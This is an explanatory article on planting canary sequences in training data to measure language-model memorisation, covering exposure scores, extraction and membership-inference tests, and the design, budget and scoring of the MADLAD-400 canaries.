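# Generic and natural-looking canaries for measuring memorisation of outlier training data

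## What canaries are and how memorisation is scored on them

In machine learning, a canary is an artificial sequence that researchers plant in a model's training data so that they can later test whether the model memorised it. Language models learn from collections of text too large for anyone to read, which contain card numbers, private emails and other things the models should not reproduce. Researchers cannot check every real sentence, but they know a canary's wording, how often it appeared and which other sequences could equally well have been planted instead.

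Most canaries resemble the text around them. A few are strings of random tokens that resemble nothing in the corpus. These include the "generic" canaries of MADLAD-400, a collection of web text in 419 languages that Google DeepMind released in 2023 and used to train translation models. Researchers score both kinds with the same tests, but the results mean different things.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

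A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each a word, part of a word or sometimes a single character. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) notes that after "Mary had a little", a good model of English gives "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one, even though "the" is much more common. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the tokens before it.

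Training consists of running the model over the corpus and adjusting its internal numbers in small steps so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. These adjustments reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A translation model is trained the same way, except that it first receives a source text, and the loss covers only the target text it should produce. Nothing in the procedure separates the general regularities of language from the particulars of one example, so lowering the loss on a sentence that contains a phone number also makes that phone number more probable.

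With logarithms to base 2, the loss comes out in bits. A token with probability one half costs one bit; a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. Average the bits over the tokens of a text, raise 2 to that power, and the result is the text's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options open at each step. Take a four-digit code with one token per digit. A model without any information about the code gives each digit a probability of 1/10, so the code costs 13.29 bits in all and has a perplexity of 10. If training raises each of those probabilities to 0.9, the cost falls to 0.61 bits and the perplexity to 1.11. (In *The Secret Sharer*, "log-perplexity" means the total number of bits, not the average per token. For sequences of equal length the ordering is the same.)

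### Why reproducing a passage proves little by itself

When a model reproduces a long, unusual passage from its training data word for word, it has usually memorised the passage. But a capable model will also complete text it never trained on if the text is predictable enough, so reproducing a predictable passage is weaker evidence of memorisation.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could supply the last 50 tokens of passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. They favoured passages that occur in it many times. A GPT-Neo model trained on the Pile completed 40% of the passages exactly. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on a different collection, still completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases.

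In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted from a corpus the passages that a model had completed, trained a new model from scratch on the remainder and tested it on the same passages. When they deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed up to 40% of the passages, and every one of these that they looked up had near-duplicates in the corpus. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a passage, about 1% of the completions remained, and these tended to be patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

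False positives are most common with short passages. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, 50-token openings from Wikipedia entries and checked whether it continued them exactly. For 10-token continuations, it succeeded on 7.54% of 5,000 training passages. It also succeeded on 1.84% of 5,000 passages from entries dated after the training data ended, which set the false-positive floor. Predictability alone would therefore produce about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The same comparison shows that telling a model to repeat a passage included in the prompt does not measure memorisation, because the model reproduces training text and new text at equal rates.

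Raw perplexity has the same defect as raw reproduction. Any decent model of English will assign a lower perplexity to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Low perplexity is evidence of memorisation only when comparable text that the model did not train on has higher perplexity.

For real documents, it is hard to find comparable text that the model was not trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, point out that text written after a model's training cutoff differs from earlier text in its dates, names and subjects, so a gap in scores may have nothing to do with training. One of their remedies is to choose the text at random from a known set before anyone trains on it. The rest of the set is then a fair control, because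 each member was equally likely to be chosen.

### The Secret Sharer and the exposure score

Canary testing began with *The Secret Sharer*, by Carlini and colleagues. Their canary is a fixed format with blanks filled by a secret. The testers draw the secret uniformly at random from a fully specified set, such as all nine-digit numbers. They insert the completed sequence into the training data, once or many times, and train the model as usual. Then they compare the probability the model assigns to the canary with the probabilities it assigns to the same format filled with other secrets. Since all these sequences share the format, any advantage the canary has beyond luck comes from training.

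In one demonstration, researchers inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into the Penn Treebank, five megabytes of financial news, and trained a small model that predicts one character at a time. Of the billion possible numbers, the model gave the inserted one the highest probability, at 14.63 bits. The second most probable, 281265117, differs by one digit and scored 18.56 bits, making it about 15 times less probable.

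To turn such a list into a score, they defined exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidate secrets) − log₂(rank of the canary)

The candidate that the model finds most probable has rank 1. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, planted four-digit codes and scored all 10,000 possible codes against each one. A code that ranks first has the maximum exposure of 13.29 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of 10,000. Exposure falls by one bit each time the rank doubles, so a code at rank 100 has 6.64 bits, one at rank 5,000 has 1 bit, and one in last place has 0.

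A canary that had no effect on the model has a random rank among the candidates, so its chance of reaching an exposure of *e* bits is about 2 to the power of −*e*. That is one in a hundred for 6.64 bits and one in ten thousand for 13.29. Some canaries in a large batch should therefore score high without any memorisation, which is a reason not to report only the highest score. Zhang and colleagues prove a general form of this result. If testers declare a canary memorised whenever it ranks among the top *k* of *N* candidates, and if they drew it uniformly and independently of the model's training, they raise a false alarm at most *k*/*N* of the time. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) recommends comparing the whole batch with random guessing, for which the median exposure is 1 and the mean about 1.44. The mean is higher because the logarithm gives extra weight to lucky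 ranks.

Exposures from different spaces are not directly comparable. In the largest space that Carlini and colleagues describe, the canary was eight words, each drawn at random from the model's vocabulary of 267,735. They inserted it five times into WikiText-103, 500 megabytes of cleaned English Wikipedia, and trained many versions of a word-level model, among the best of its day, with different training settings. One random word carries about 18 bits and eight carry 144, so an exposure of 144 means the canary ranked first among about 10⁴³ candidates. The researchers expected extraction to become possible at this level. The version that best predicted ordinary text crossed it, but others predicted almost as well and memorised the canary much less. The settings therefore had a large effect on memorisation that a developer watching only accuracy would have missed.

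They also tested a translation model trained on 100,000 English–Vietnamese sentence pairs. The canary was an English sentence containing a social security number, paired with its Vietnamese translation. To score it, they gave the model the source sentence and then the correct target words one by one, and added up each target word's negative log-probability in bits. After one insertion, the canary was about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and after four insertions the model had completely memorised it.

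Exposure over a large space has to be estimated, because nobody can list 10⁴³ candidates. The simplest method is to draw a random sample of alternative secrets, find the fraction that the model makes at least as probable as the canary, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction. A sample of 1,000 can resolve ranks only down to one in a thousand, or about 10 bits of exposure. To estimate higher exposures, Carlini and colleagues fitted a skewed version of the normal distribution to the scores of the sampled alternatives and measured the area of the tail beyond the canary. A statistical test on a million samples from the nine-digit experiment found no mismatch between the curve and the data. The curve-based estimate has no upper limit, which helps distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that ranks first by a wide margin. However, it depends on the shape of the curve in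 a region with no samples, so a figure such as 144 should be read with caution. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results from the two methods at low exposures, with 256 unseen canaries as the comparison.

In a second set of experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues planted longer codes, of the form PRJ-TQW7-2KMP, and ranked each against 19,999 random decoys, which limits the score to 14.29 bits. There are 2⁴³ possible codes of that form, so a canary that ranks first in the sample may still rank below a great many codes outside it.

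### Extraction and membership inference

Unlike exposure, an extraction test doesn't require a list of candidates. The tester prompts the model with the opening of a training sequence and compares the continuation with the real one. Carlini and colleagues (2022) define a string as extractable if the model produces it exactly, using greedy decoding, when prompted with the text that preceded it in training. Greedy decoding means always choosing the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the prompt "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

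Extraction depends heavily on how much context the prompt contains. In the same study, the largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced 33% of the test sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. A failed extraction therefore shows only that the prompt used did not work.

Extraction tests on canaries need controls, as tests on real text do, at least when the canaries contain guessable language. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generate two sets of canaries by the same procedure, insert one set in the training data and hold back the other. They prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a canary and compare its next 10 tokens with the true ones, allowing up to five token edits. They report the lift, which is the number of inserted canaries the model completes minus the number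 of held-back canaries it completes.

Membership inference is an easier task, because the tester already has the complete sequence and only has to decide whether it was in the training data. The tester usually computes a score from the model's loss on the sequence and labels the sequence a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members labelled as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members labelled as members. Loosening the threshold raises both rates.

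Average accuracy is a poor summary of such a test. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is a threat to anyone. A simple loss threshold on a real image classifier resembled the second attack, with 60% accuracy but a true-positive rate of zero at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They recommend fixing the false-positive rate at a low value and reporting how many members the attack still finds.

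With canaries, the held-back set gives the false-positive rate directly, and membership inference and exposure become nearly the same measurement. Jagielski converts between them by setting the threshold at the median loss of the inserted canaries. This fixes the true-positive rate at 50%, and the false-positive rate is then 2 to the power of minus the median exposure. A median exposure of 6.64 bits therefore corresponds to detecting half the inserted canaries while wrongly flagging 1% of the held-back ones.

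### What each test can miss

*TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, treats the three tests as uses of one quantity, the probability of the text under the model. Membership inference compares this probability with a threshold, exposure ranks it among those of decoys, and extraction looks only at the model's output. The tests often disagree, even though they are related in this way.

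Exposure and membership inference can detect traces of a canary that are too weak to affect what the model writes, and that an extraction test would therefore miss. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini and colleagues) tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, and found an exposure of 10 for a canary inserted 10,000 times among a billion training sequences. Training had made that canary about a thousand times more likely than a random alternative, but it was still far from extractable.

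A secret can rank first among all candidates and still not appear in the model's output. In the Penn Treebank experiment, the planted number ranked first as a whole and began with 2, but the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong. With about a billion candidates, *The Secret Sharer* found that extraction always worked above an exposure of 33 and never below 31. But it used the model's probabilities to guide a search through the tree of possible secrets, which is a much stronger method than typing a prompt and reading the reply. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore report exposure and recovery separately.

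Later measurements suggest an even weaker link between these scores and extraction. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested how well per-canary scores predict which canaries a tester can extract, using the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A loss-based score reached 0.691 and exposure 0.689. A third score reached only 0.544, although it had separated members from non-members almost perfectly on several models, with AUCs above 0.96, in a separate audit with different training set-ups. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known membership attacks on models of up to a billion parameters. Under ordinary training conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7, and its success on a given example was not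 correlated with whether they could extract that example.

A likely reason is that exposure and membership inference, with proper controls, measure how much training raised a sequence's probability relative to comparable sequences, while extraction depends on the sequence's final probability. Training can make a bizarre string a billion times more probable and still leave it too improbable ever to appear, whereas a commonplace string needs hardly any increase. Cooper and colleagues found many passages of the first kind in a real book. Using a later novel by the same author as the control, they judged that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably extract only 12.3% of it verbatim.

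Unlike the other two, extraction shows the leak itself. If the secret is long and random, a model would almost never produce it by chance, so the result needs little statistical argument.

### Like the data or unlike it

The designer of a canary has to decide how closely it should resemble the rest of the training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues found that the exact wording of a canary's format mattered little, but that the space from which its random part was drawn mattered a great deal. They advised using sequences far outside the data distribution to estimate the worst case, and sequences from within it to get closer to the average case. They preferred sequences from outside the distribution. A random string doesn't help a model with its task, so whatever the model retains of one is unintended memorisation, whereas retaining a helpful, ordinary phrase might be desirable.

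Mitchell and colleagues describe the same decision as a trade-off. An outlier can strongly influence training and so give a clear signal, but a light form of fine-tuning may be unable to learn one that lies too far out, and a low score would then be weak evidence about real records. A canary that resembles users' own text gives them better reassurance about data like theirs. However, a model can guess part of such a canary from ordinary language, so testers have to subtract that part before counting the rest as memorisation.

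## How canaries are generated, from recombined real text to random tokens

The MADLAD-400 dataset comes with canaries at almost every point between ordinary text and pure noise, so it illustrates many ways to generate them. In *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) trained translation models of up to 10.7 billion parameters on the dataset and wanted to study what such models memorise. The usual extraction tests work poorly on translation. A sentence has far fewer acceptable translations than possible continuations, so a good model can sometimes produce the exact training target without having memorised it.

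Most of the methods Kudugunta and colleagues use to generate canaries alter real text, an approach they borrowed from the technical report on PaLM 2, an earlier Google language model. They wanted canaries that were outliers but still had enough in common with ordinary data for the results to be relevant to practical risks. Only the generic canaries use no real text.

The recipes differ in which patterns of real text they preserve, such as which tokens are common, which language they belong to, which tend to follow each other and which go with a given topic. A model can use these patterns to guess part of the canary.

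Two invented sentences show how the recipes work:

> The last ferry leaves the old harbour at nine o'clock
>
> My aunt keeps some brown hens behind her small bakery

Each example has ten words, and every word counts as one token. Chunks and prefixes are five tokens long here, while the real recipes use between 20 and 200. Slashes mark where pieces meet.

### Canaries in a single language

| Recipe | Example | What survives of real text |
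|---|---|---|
| `interleave` | The last ferry leaves the / My aunt keeps some brown / old harbour at nine o'clock / hens behind her small bakery | Language, token frequencies, both topics, and word order within each chunk |
| `training_prefix` | The last ferry leaves the / мир ção 47 ung lok | Everything in the opening, nothing after it |
| `shuffle` | nine the old leaves The o'clock ferry at harbour last | Language, token frequencies and topic, but no word order |

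To make an `interleave` canary, Kudugunta and colleagues took two real documents in the same language, cut them into chunks of 20 tokens and alternated the chunks, keeping each document's chunks in order. In a long canary, about 19 of every 20 pairs of adjacent tokens were also adjacent in the original text, and the only new pairs are those where two chunks meet.

The two original documents come from the same corpus, so when a model completes a chunk correctly, the tester can't tell whether it learned the chunk from the original document or from the canary. The points where one chunk ends and the next begins give better evidence, because the model has to switch to the right place in the other document.

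Short texts cause another problem. The appendix describes the recipes as working on documents, but according to the canaries' datasheet, each canary comes from a sentence-level example. Interleaving leaves a sentence of 20 tokens or fewer whole, so two such sentences would end up side by side, with a single odd transition between them.

A `training_prefix` canary begins with 100 tokens of real text, followed by tokens drawn uniformly at random from the model's whole vocabulary. That vocabulary has about 256,000 entries and covers hundreds of languages, so the random tokens mix scripts and word fragments that would never appear together in a real document.

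For `shuffle`, the researchers put the tokens of one real document in random order, so each token appears as often as in the original. Some of the topic survives, since a shuffled article about ferries still has many words about harbours and timetables.

Kudugunta and colleagues regard `shuffle` as the farthest of the three from natural text and place `training_prefix` in between. This is reasonable for whole sequences, because a `training_prefix` canary contains a long stretch of untouched text. Its random tail, however, is harder to predict per token than any shuffled document. Suppose that "the" makes up one token in twenty of a document. Once a model has identified the language, it can give "the" a probability of about 1/20 at any position in the shuffled version, which means a loss of 4.3 bits wherever "the" occurs. In a uniformly random tail every token is equally likely, so without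 memorisation even an ideal model has an average loss of about 18 bits per token.

Shuffled text is still very hard to guess. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a hundred different tokens have about 10¹⁵⁸. Repeated words reduce the number, since swapping one "the" for another leaves the text the same, but a model that reproduces a long shuffled passage has almost certainly memorised it, even if the prompt listed all the words.

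### Canaries for translation

The two sides of a translation example are in languages with different grammars, so it is hard to alter both sides consistently. There are also far more language pairs than languages, and many pairs have little data. Kudugunta and colleagues therefore grouped most of these canaries by target language and used no real text on the source side. This also avoided using up text in the source languages, some of which have very little.

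The researchers made the random sources in two ways. A fully random source has nothing in common with any other. A `random_prefix` source starts with the same 100 tokens as every other `random_prefix` source for that target language, then continues with its own random tokens. The target is real text, either interleaved in chunks of 50 tokens or shuffled. Combining the two source types with the two target types gives four types of canary. For the largest language pairs, the researchers added two more types with real text in both the source and the target.

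With Spanish as the target language, the six types look like this:

| Type | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| `random_prefix_interleave` | ung 47 мир ção lok / tava ша 8 nych ira | El último ferri sale del / Mi tía cría gallinas marrones / viejo puerto a las nueve / detrás de su pequeña panadería |
| `random_prefix_shuffle` | ung 47 мир ção lok / zio ken 31 ina rach | viejo nueve El a ferri puerto las del sale último |
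| `fully_random_interleave` | ова tod 5 sche ko lim ște 88 fou ẹni | Mi tía cría gallinas marrones / El último ferri sale del / detrás de su pequeña panadería / viejo puerto a las nueve |
| `fully_random_shuffle` | gra 12 ић mbo tten uva ző 6 pli ска | panadería su marrones Mi detrás cría pequeña de gallinas tía |
| `interleaved_both` | The last ferry leaves the / My aunt keeps some brown / old harbour at nine o'clock / hens behind her small bakery | El último ferri sale del / Mi tía cría gallinas marrones / viejo puerto a las nueve / detrás de su pequeña panadería |
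| `interleaved_mislabeled_to` | The same English text, with a request for Polish | The same Spanish text |

In the four types with random sources, the source has none of the regularities of real text. An interleaved target keeps its language, topics, token frequencies and most of its local order, while a shuffled target loses the order. Source and target no longer share any meaning, so the model can't produce the target by translating and must have stored a connection between this particular noise and this particular text. It may still have learned fragments of an interleaved target from the original sentences, so the tester still needs held-back controls.

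An `interleaved_both` canary is the closest of the six to ordinary translation data. It keeps both languages, both topics and nearly all of the local order. Much of the meaning still matches between source and target, although the 50-token cuts rarely fall at corresponding points because translations differ in length and word order. If the model produces the right target, it may just have translated well. Many sentences are also shorter than 50 tokens, and interleaving two of those would leave two correct translations, one after the other.

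For `interleaved_mislabeled_to`, Kudugunta and colleagues also changed the marker at the start of the source that specifies the output language. They drew the new language at random from the 21 that have enough data. In the example, a model that follows the marker will write Polish. If it writes the exact Spanish target, it is probably reproducing the example from memory instead of following the marker. This canary type preserves everything that `interleaved_both` does, except the match between the requested language and the target.

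### Generic canaries and the shared prefix

Each of the 80,400 generic canaries is a string of random tokens, with no text from real documents. The same string serves as both source and target, so the model is trained to reproduce the string it receives. A test that includes the whole source therefore also gives the model the answer. Kudugunta and colleagues suggest that these canaries may help researchers understand how models memorise extreme outliers.

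They divided the canaries evenly among four types, which gives 20,100 of each. One type is random from beginning to end. In the other three, the canaries share a prefix of 50, 100 or 200 tokens and then continue with random tokens of their own. The ferry and the hens have no place in these recipes, so the examples consist only of noise:

- `fully_random`: tava 31 ша nych lok ște ova 8 ken ira
- `random_prefix`: ung 47 мир ção zio / ẹni 5 rach lim tod
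- another `random_prefix` canary from the same group: ung 47 мир ção zio / 88 sche ина fou ko

Generic canaries, whose tokens are drawn uniformly at random, keep none of the language, topic or local order of real text. Unlike shuffled text, they don't keep its token frequencies either. A uniform draw picks "the" once in 256,000 tokens on average, as often as it picks a fragment of a rarely used script. Most entries in a large multilingual vocabulary are uncommon in any given text, so a typical generic canary consists almost entirely of tokens that the model seldom has to produce, in combinations absent from its training data.

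The shared prefix imitates real text such as forms, email headers and licence notices, which begin with the same words in thousands of documents and then differ in the details. Because every canary in a group begins with the same prefix, the model is trained on the prefix far more often than on any one continuation. Testers can compare canaries with prefixes of 0, 50, 100 and 200 tokens to find out whether a long, familiar opening makes it easier or harder for the model to memorise what follows.

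The prefix can't identify a single canary, however well the model has memorised the group. Suppose 20,100 different canaries share one prefix and appear equally often, and the model has learned all of them perfectly. Given only the prefix, the model should assign each continuation a probability of 1/20,100, or 14.3 bits. Greedy decoding follows a single path, so a tester who prompted with the prefix alone would recover at most one canary and record the rest as failures, even though the model had memorised them all.

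Adding a few tokens specific to each canary solves this problem. With 256,000 possible tokens, the first token after the prefix identifies about 92% of the canaries in such a group, and the first two almost always identify all of them. The tester should then score only the tokens after the prefix, because the model learns the prefix from the whole group. Control strings also need the same prefix. Otherwise they will look less familiar than the canaries for reasons unrelated to the unique parts.

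The figure of 20,100 is an upper limit. Kudugunta and colleagues specify one prefix per target language for the translation canaries, but they don't say whether a whole group of generic canaries uses the same prefix. They also don't say whether 80,400 is the number of different strings or includes repeated copies. If fewer strings share a prefix, each one's probability rises, but the prefix still fits every canary in the group equally well.

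A shared prefix may also make the canaries less independent of one another. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, trained a 220-million-parameter translation model on English–German sentence pairs, then reversed the training on selected examples to make them less probable. The model also unlearned similar training examples, but similar examples it had never trained on were hardly affected. The model had apparently stored related training examples partly together. If a model stores canaries with a common opening in the same way, a thousand of them provide less evidence than a thousand unrelated ones, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will overstate its precision.

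### The canary budget

Random or scrambled text doesn't help a model learn to translate, so Kudugunta and colleagues limited how much of it they added to each language's data. They made canaries only for languages with more than 50,000 samples and capped them at 0.05% of a language's data. They used a lower proportion for small languages than for most larger ones, on the intuition that the model can tolerate less noise in a small language before it gets worse at that language. They also used fewer types of canary for small languages, because dividing a handful of canaries among three types would leave too few of each to measure anything.

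Repetition uses up the same budget. A canary that appears 100 times takes as many places as 100 canaries that appear once. The researchers wanted a wide range of repetition counts, since repetition has a large effect on memorisation, but they also wanted enough different strings at each count for a meaningful result. These are the allocations for five of the fourteen size groups in the single-language data:

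| Samples in the language | Recipes | Canaries per language, with repeats | Different strings | Most repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200 million | `interleave`, `training_prefix`, `shuffle` | 31,500 | 4,020 | 100 |
| 20 to 200 million | `interleave`, `training_prefix`, `shuffle` | 7,020 | 570 | 100 |
| 6 to 20 million | `interleave`, `training_prefix`, `shuffle` | 1,200 | 327 | 25 |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | `interleave`, `shuffle` | 20 | 10 | 4 |
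| 50,000 to 60,000 | `interleave` | 5 | 4 | 2 |

In a language of the largest group, only 60 strings (20 per recipe) appear 100 times each, but they take up 6,000 of the 31,500 places. A language of the smallest group has just four strings, three that appear once and one that appears twice. Four strings are too few to draw a conclusion about that language, so a tester would have to pool the results from many small languages.

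The published totals count every copy of a canary. The single-language data contain 1,279,635 canaries, but the repetition counts imply only about 160,000 different strings, planted eight times each on average. The smaller number is the right one for planning an experiment, because copies of the same string are not separate observations.

The translation canaries follow a similar scheme. Target languages with more than 20 million examples have all four canary types that use random sources, while those with fewer than 100,000 have only `random_prefix_interleave`. The two types that use real sources exist only for language pairs with at least 500,000 examples. Each of these pairs has 60 canaries, counting repeats, with 30 of each type. Within a type, ten strings appear once, five appear twice and two appear five times.

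Kudugunta and colleagues report the following totals:

| Group | Canaries, as reported |
|---|---|
| Single-language | 1,279,635 |
| Translation, random sources | 565,476 |
| Translation, real sources | 21,120 |
| Translation, stated total | 585,596 |
| Generic | 80,400 |
| All canaries | 1,945,631 |

The two translation subtotals add up to 586,596, which is 1,000 more than the stated total. The mistake seems to be in the addition, because both subtotals match the paper's breakdown. The 352 qualifying language pairs, with 60 canaries each, give 21,120, and the allocations by language add up to 565,476. The overall total should therefore probably be 1,946,631. Either way, the canaries make up about 0.0026% of the training data, or roughly one example in 38,000.

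### Why a tester might prefer random tokens

Chance can't plausibly explain the recall of a long random string. If the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and the tester checks 50 of them, the probability of a lucky match is

(1/256,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 1/10²⁷⁰.

This figure doesn't depend on which tokens the model tends to produce, because a canary drawn uniformly and independently of the model is equally likely to match any sequence of 50 tokens. If a tester made a million attempts at each of the 80,400 generic canaries, the probability of at least one match by chance would still be below 1 in 10²⁵⁹. The calculation assumes that the prompt leaves out the tokens being matched, which takes some care when source and target are the same.

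False positives are far more likely with natural text than with random tokens. Cooper and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 1.84% for 10-token continuations of Wikipedia text. For 10 uniformly random tokens, the rate is about 1 in 10⁵⁴, and even two tokens would match by chance only once in 66 billion attempts. A tester can therefore learn something from a very short match of random tokens, and can use most of the canary as the prompt.

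Random canaries also make it easy to produce the controls that exposure and membership inference need. A random-number generator can supply as many fresh strings as the tester wants, all from exactly the same distribution as the planted ones. For natural-looking canaries, the tester has to find more documents of the same kind and process them in the same way.

Random tokens don't use any real text, which matters most for small languages. If a language has only 50,000 samples, each scrambled document takes a place in training that a much-needed real one could have had. Generic canaries belong to no language, so no single language loses training data to them. They still take up training time, and the model still has to adjust to them.

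They also contain no private information. The datasheet for the MADLAD-400 canaries says that those built from web text may include confidential or sensitive material, although the modifications make this less likely. An `interleave` chunk of 20 tokens is long enough to hold a name and a telephone number, and repeating a canary that contained them 100 times could cause the kind of leak the test was meant to measure. Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument for artificial canaries, which developers can inspect freely and repeat without putting a real person's data at greater risk.

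Mitchell and colleagues still used the basic recipe as one of several baselines in their 2026 comparison, drawing 60 tokens uniformly at random from a multilingual vocabulary of about 260,000. Their main proposal is to have a language model write unusual text by sampling at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely to be chosen. They note that as the temperature rises without limit, this method approaches uniform random sampling.

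### How random tokens differ from real secrets

Few real secrets look like a generic canary. Passwords and access keys are random, but they draw on a small set of characters that the model uses all the time, and they usually follow ordinary words such as "password" or "account number". A string that jumps between Cyrillic, Portuguese word endings and stray digits has no counterpart in anyone's email. Mitchell and colleagues object to canaries containing tokens or combinations that couldn't occur in user data, because an attack on them is less plausible as an attack on users. The same objection applies to most uniformly random strings from a multilingual vocabulary.

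Generic canaries and short secrets such as card numbers also differ greatly in how much information the model has to store. A random 16-digit number carries 53 bits. Three random tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000 carry 54 bits, and 50 tokens carry almost 900. A model might fail to reproduce a generic canary and still be able to memorise a card number, so a negative result on long random strings is only limited evidence that short secrets are safe. `training_prefix` canaries are closer to how secrets usually appear, because natural text precedes the random part, but their random tails are just as long and multilingual.

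Ordinary data cleaning would also remove most random strings. Kudugunta and colleagues applied several filters to their translation data, and generic canaries would fail at least two of them:

- They deleted pairs longer than five tokens if the source and target overlapped by more than 75%. A generic canary has an overlap of 100%.
- They deleted pairs in which less than half of either side was in the expected script. Random tokens from hundreds of languages will rarely pass.
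- They deleted exact duplicates, which would reduce a canary planted 100 times to a single copy.

Filtering of the single-language data also removed documents with too many suspicious sentences, such as those the language detector assigned to a different language from the rest of the document. Much of the damaged text could pass these checks, because an `interleave` canary stays in one language and one script, and an `interleaved_both` pair has normal text on both sides. Translation canaries with random sources would probably fail the script filter, even though their targets would pass. Removing duplicates would affect repeated canaries of every kind.

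A tester therefore has to add generic canaries after the cleaning stage. The tester can still use them to measure how the model treats an extreme outlier in the training data, but not to show whether such an outlier would have survived cleaning. Anyone who wanted to make a model look safer than it is could also easily find and delete these canaries while leaving the private records in place. An auditor who doesn't control the training process would therefore have more reason to choose natural-looking canaries.

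### Availability and use of the MADLAD-400 canaries

The canaries are public. AllenAI's *MADLAD-400*, the hosted copy of the dataset, keeps them in a separate folder from the web text, so developers who train on the web text alone will not include any canaries. According to the datasheet, each entry contains the original text and the modified version as tokens.

If a developer converts a canary's random tokens to ordinary text and then splits the text again, neighbouring tokens may merge. For example, "un" followed by "der" may come back as the single token "under". A different model's vocabulary would divide the string differently again, which changes its length and the odds of guessing it. The project's repository, Google Research's *MADLAD-400*, provides the vocabularies and five trained models, so a tester can avoid the problem by working with the original tokens.

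The appendix gives the lengths of chunks and prefixes but not the total length of a canary. It gives repetition counts for every group except the generic canaries. Neither detail is in the repository, which lists one of the researchers as the contact for questions about the canaries.

It is also unclear whether Google trained the released models on the canaries. Kudugunta and colleagues describe the canaries as a share of the training data and explain how they limited the harm to the model, which suggests that Google did. The datasheet says only that models "can be trained" on them, which reads more like an invitation to other researchers. The paper's extraction experiment doesn't resolve this, because it used ordinary training sequences from each language.

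No published study appears to have reported memorisation results for these canaries. The released files would allow a simple first test. Each `shuffle` canary comes with its original text, so a tester could shuffle that text another thousand times and compare the probabilities that a released model gives to the published order and the new ones, which all contain exactly the same tokens. If the published orders that appear 100 times in the canary files consistently ranked among the most probable, the model would almost certainly have trained on them.

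## Why the source and target are the same, and what copying does to the test

Each generic canary in MADLAD-400 uses the same random string as source and target. This makes the canaries easy to score, but it also lets the model produce the right answer by copying the source, without memorising anything.

### Why translation is awkward to test

Kudugunta and colleagues don't explain why they used the same text for the source and target in the generic canaries. It may be because memorisation is hard to test in translation, where a good model can produce the exact target without having memorised it.

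A tester can make the task harder by cutting the source short and checking whether the model still produces the rest of the target. When the source and target are in different languages, the rest is hard to identify. Take "She said that she had already sold the house" and its German translation, "Sie sagte, dass sie das Haus schon verkauft hatte". If the tester cuts the English before "the house", the missing words correspond to "das Haus" in the middle of the German sentence, and the German words after it translate English that the model has seen. To score this fairly, the tester would need a word-by-word alignment of every pair.

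When the source and target are the same, they need no alignment, since token 51 of the source is also token 51 of the target. Random tokens also need no translation, so the test doesn't depend on translation skill, whereas a model that fails to produce a Yoruba target may just be bad at Yoruba.

The drawback is that a standard extraction attack can succeed without extracting anything, because the attacker already had the text. Kudugunta and colleagues note that membership inference might still be possible.

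### Counting only what goes beyond the prompt

Their remedy is to show the model part of the source and give credit only for text that this part doesn't contain. For same-language data, the test has three steps:

1. Give the model the first *P* tokens of a training example as its source.
2. Compare its output with the training text over a longer stretch of *S* tokens.
3. Count the example as memorised only if the whole stretch matches. The model could have copied *P* of the tokens, so the leak is the remaining *S* − *P*.

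With *P* = 5 and *S* = 10, a model given "The last ferry leaves the" has to produce "The last ferry leaves the old harbour at nine o'clock". It can copy the first five words from the input but has to recall the other five.

For translation pairs, they scale the prompt length by the ratio of target length to source length, then add the extra tokens:

*S* = *P* × (target length ÷ source length) + extra tokens

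If the target is 1.5 times as long as the source, a 50-token prompt accounts for about 75 target tokens, so a test for 50 extra tokens requires 125 matching tokens. The ratio is only a rough substitute for an alignment because translation can reorder words, but a few misplaced words make little difference when the test requires 50 extra tokens.

Kudugunta and colleagues ran this test on their 3-billion-parameter model, using ordinary training text rather than canaries. They sampled 2,000 sequences per language, with 50-token prompts and 50 extra tokens. They also ran a looser version that accepted 90% similarity on the extra tokens, measured by how many insertions, deletions and substitutions separate the two texts.

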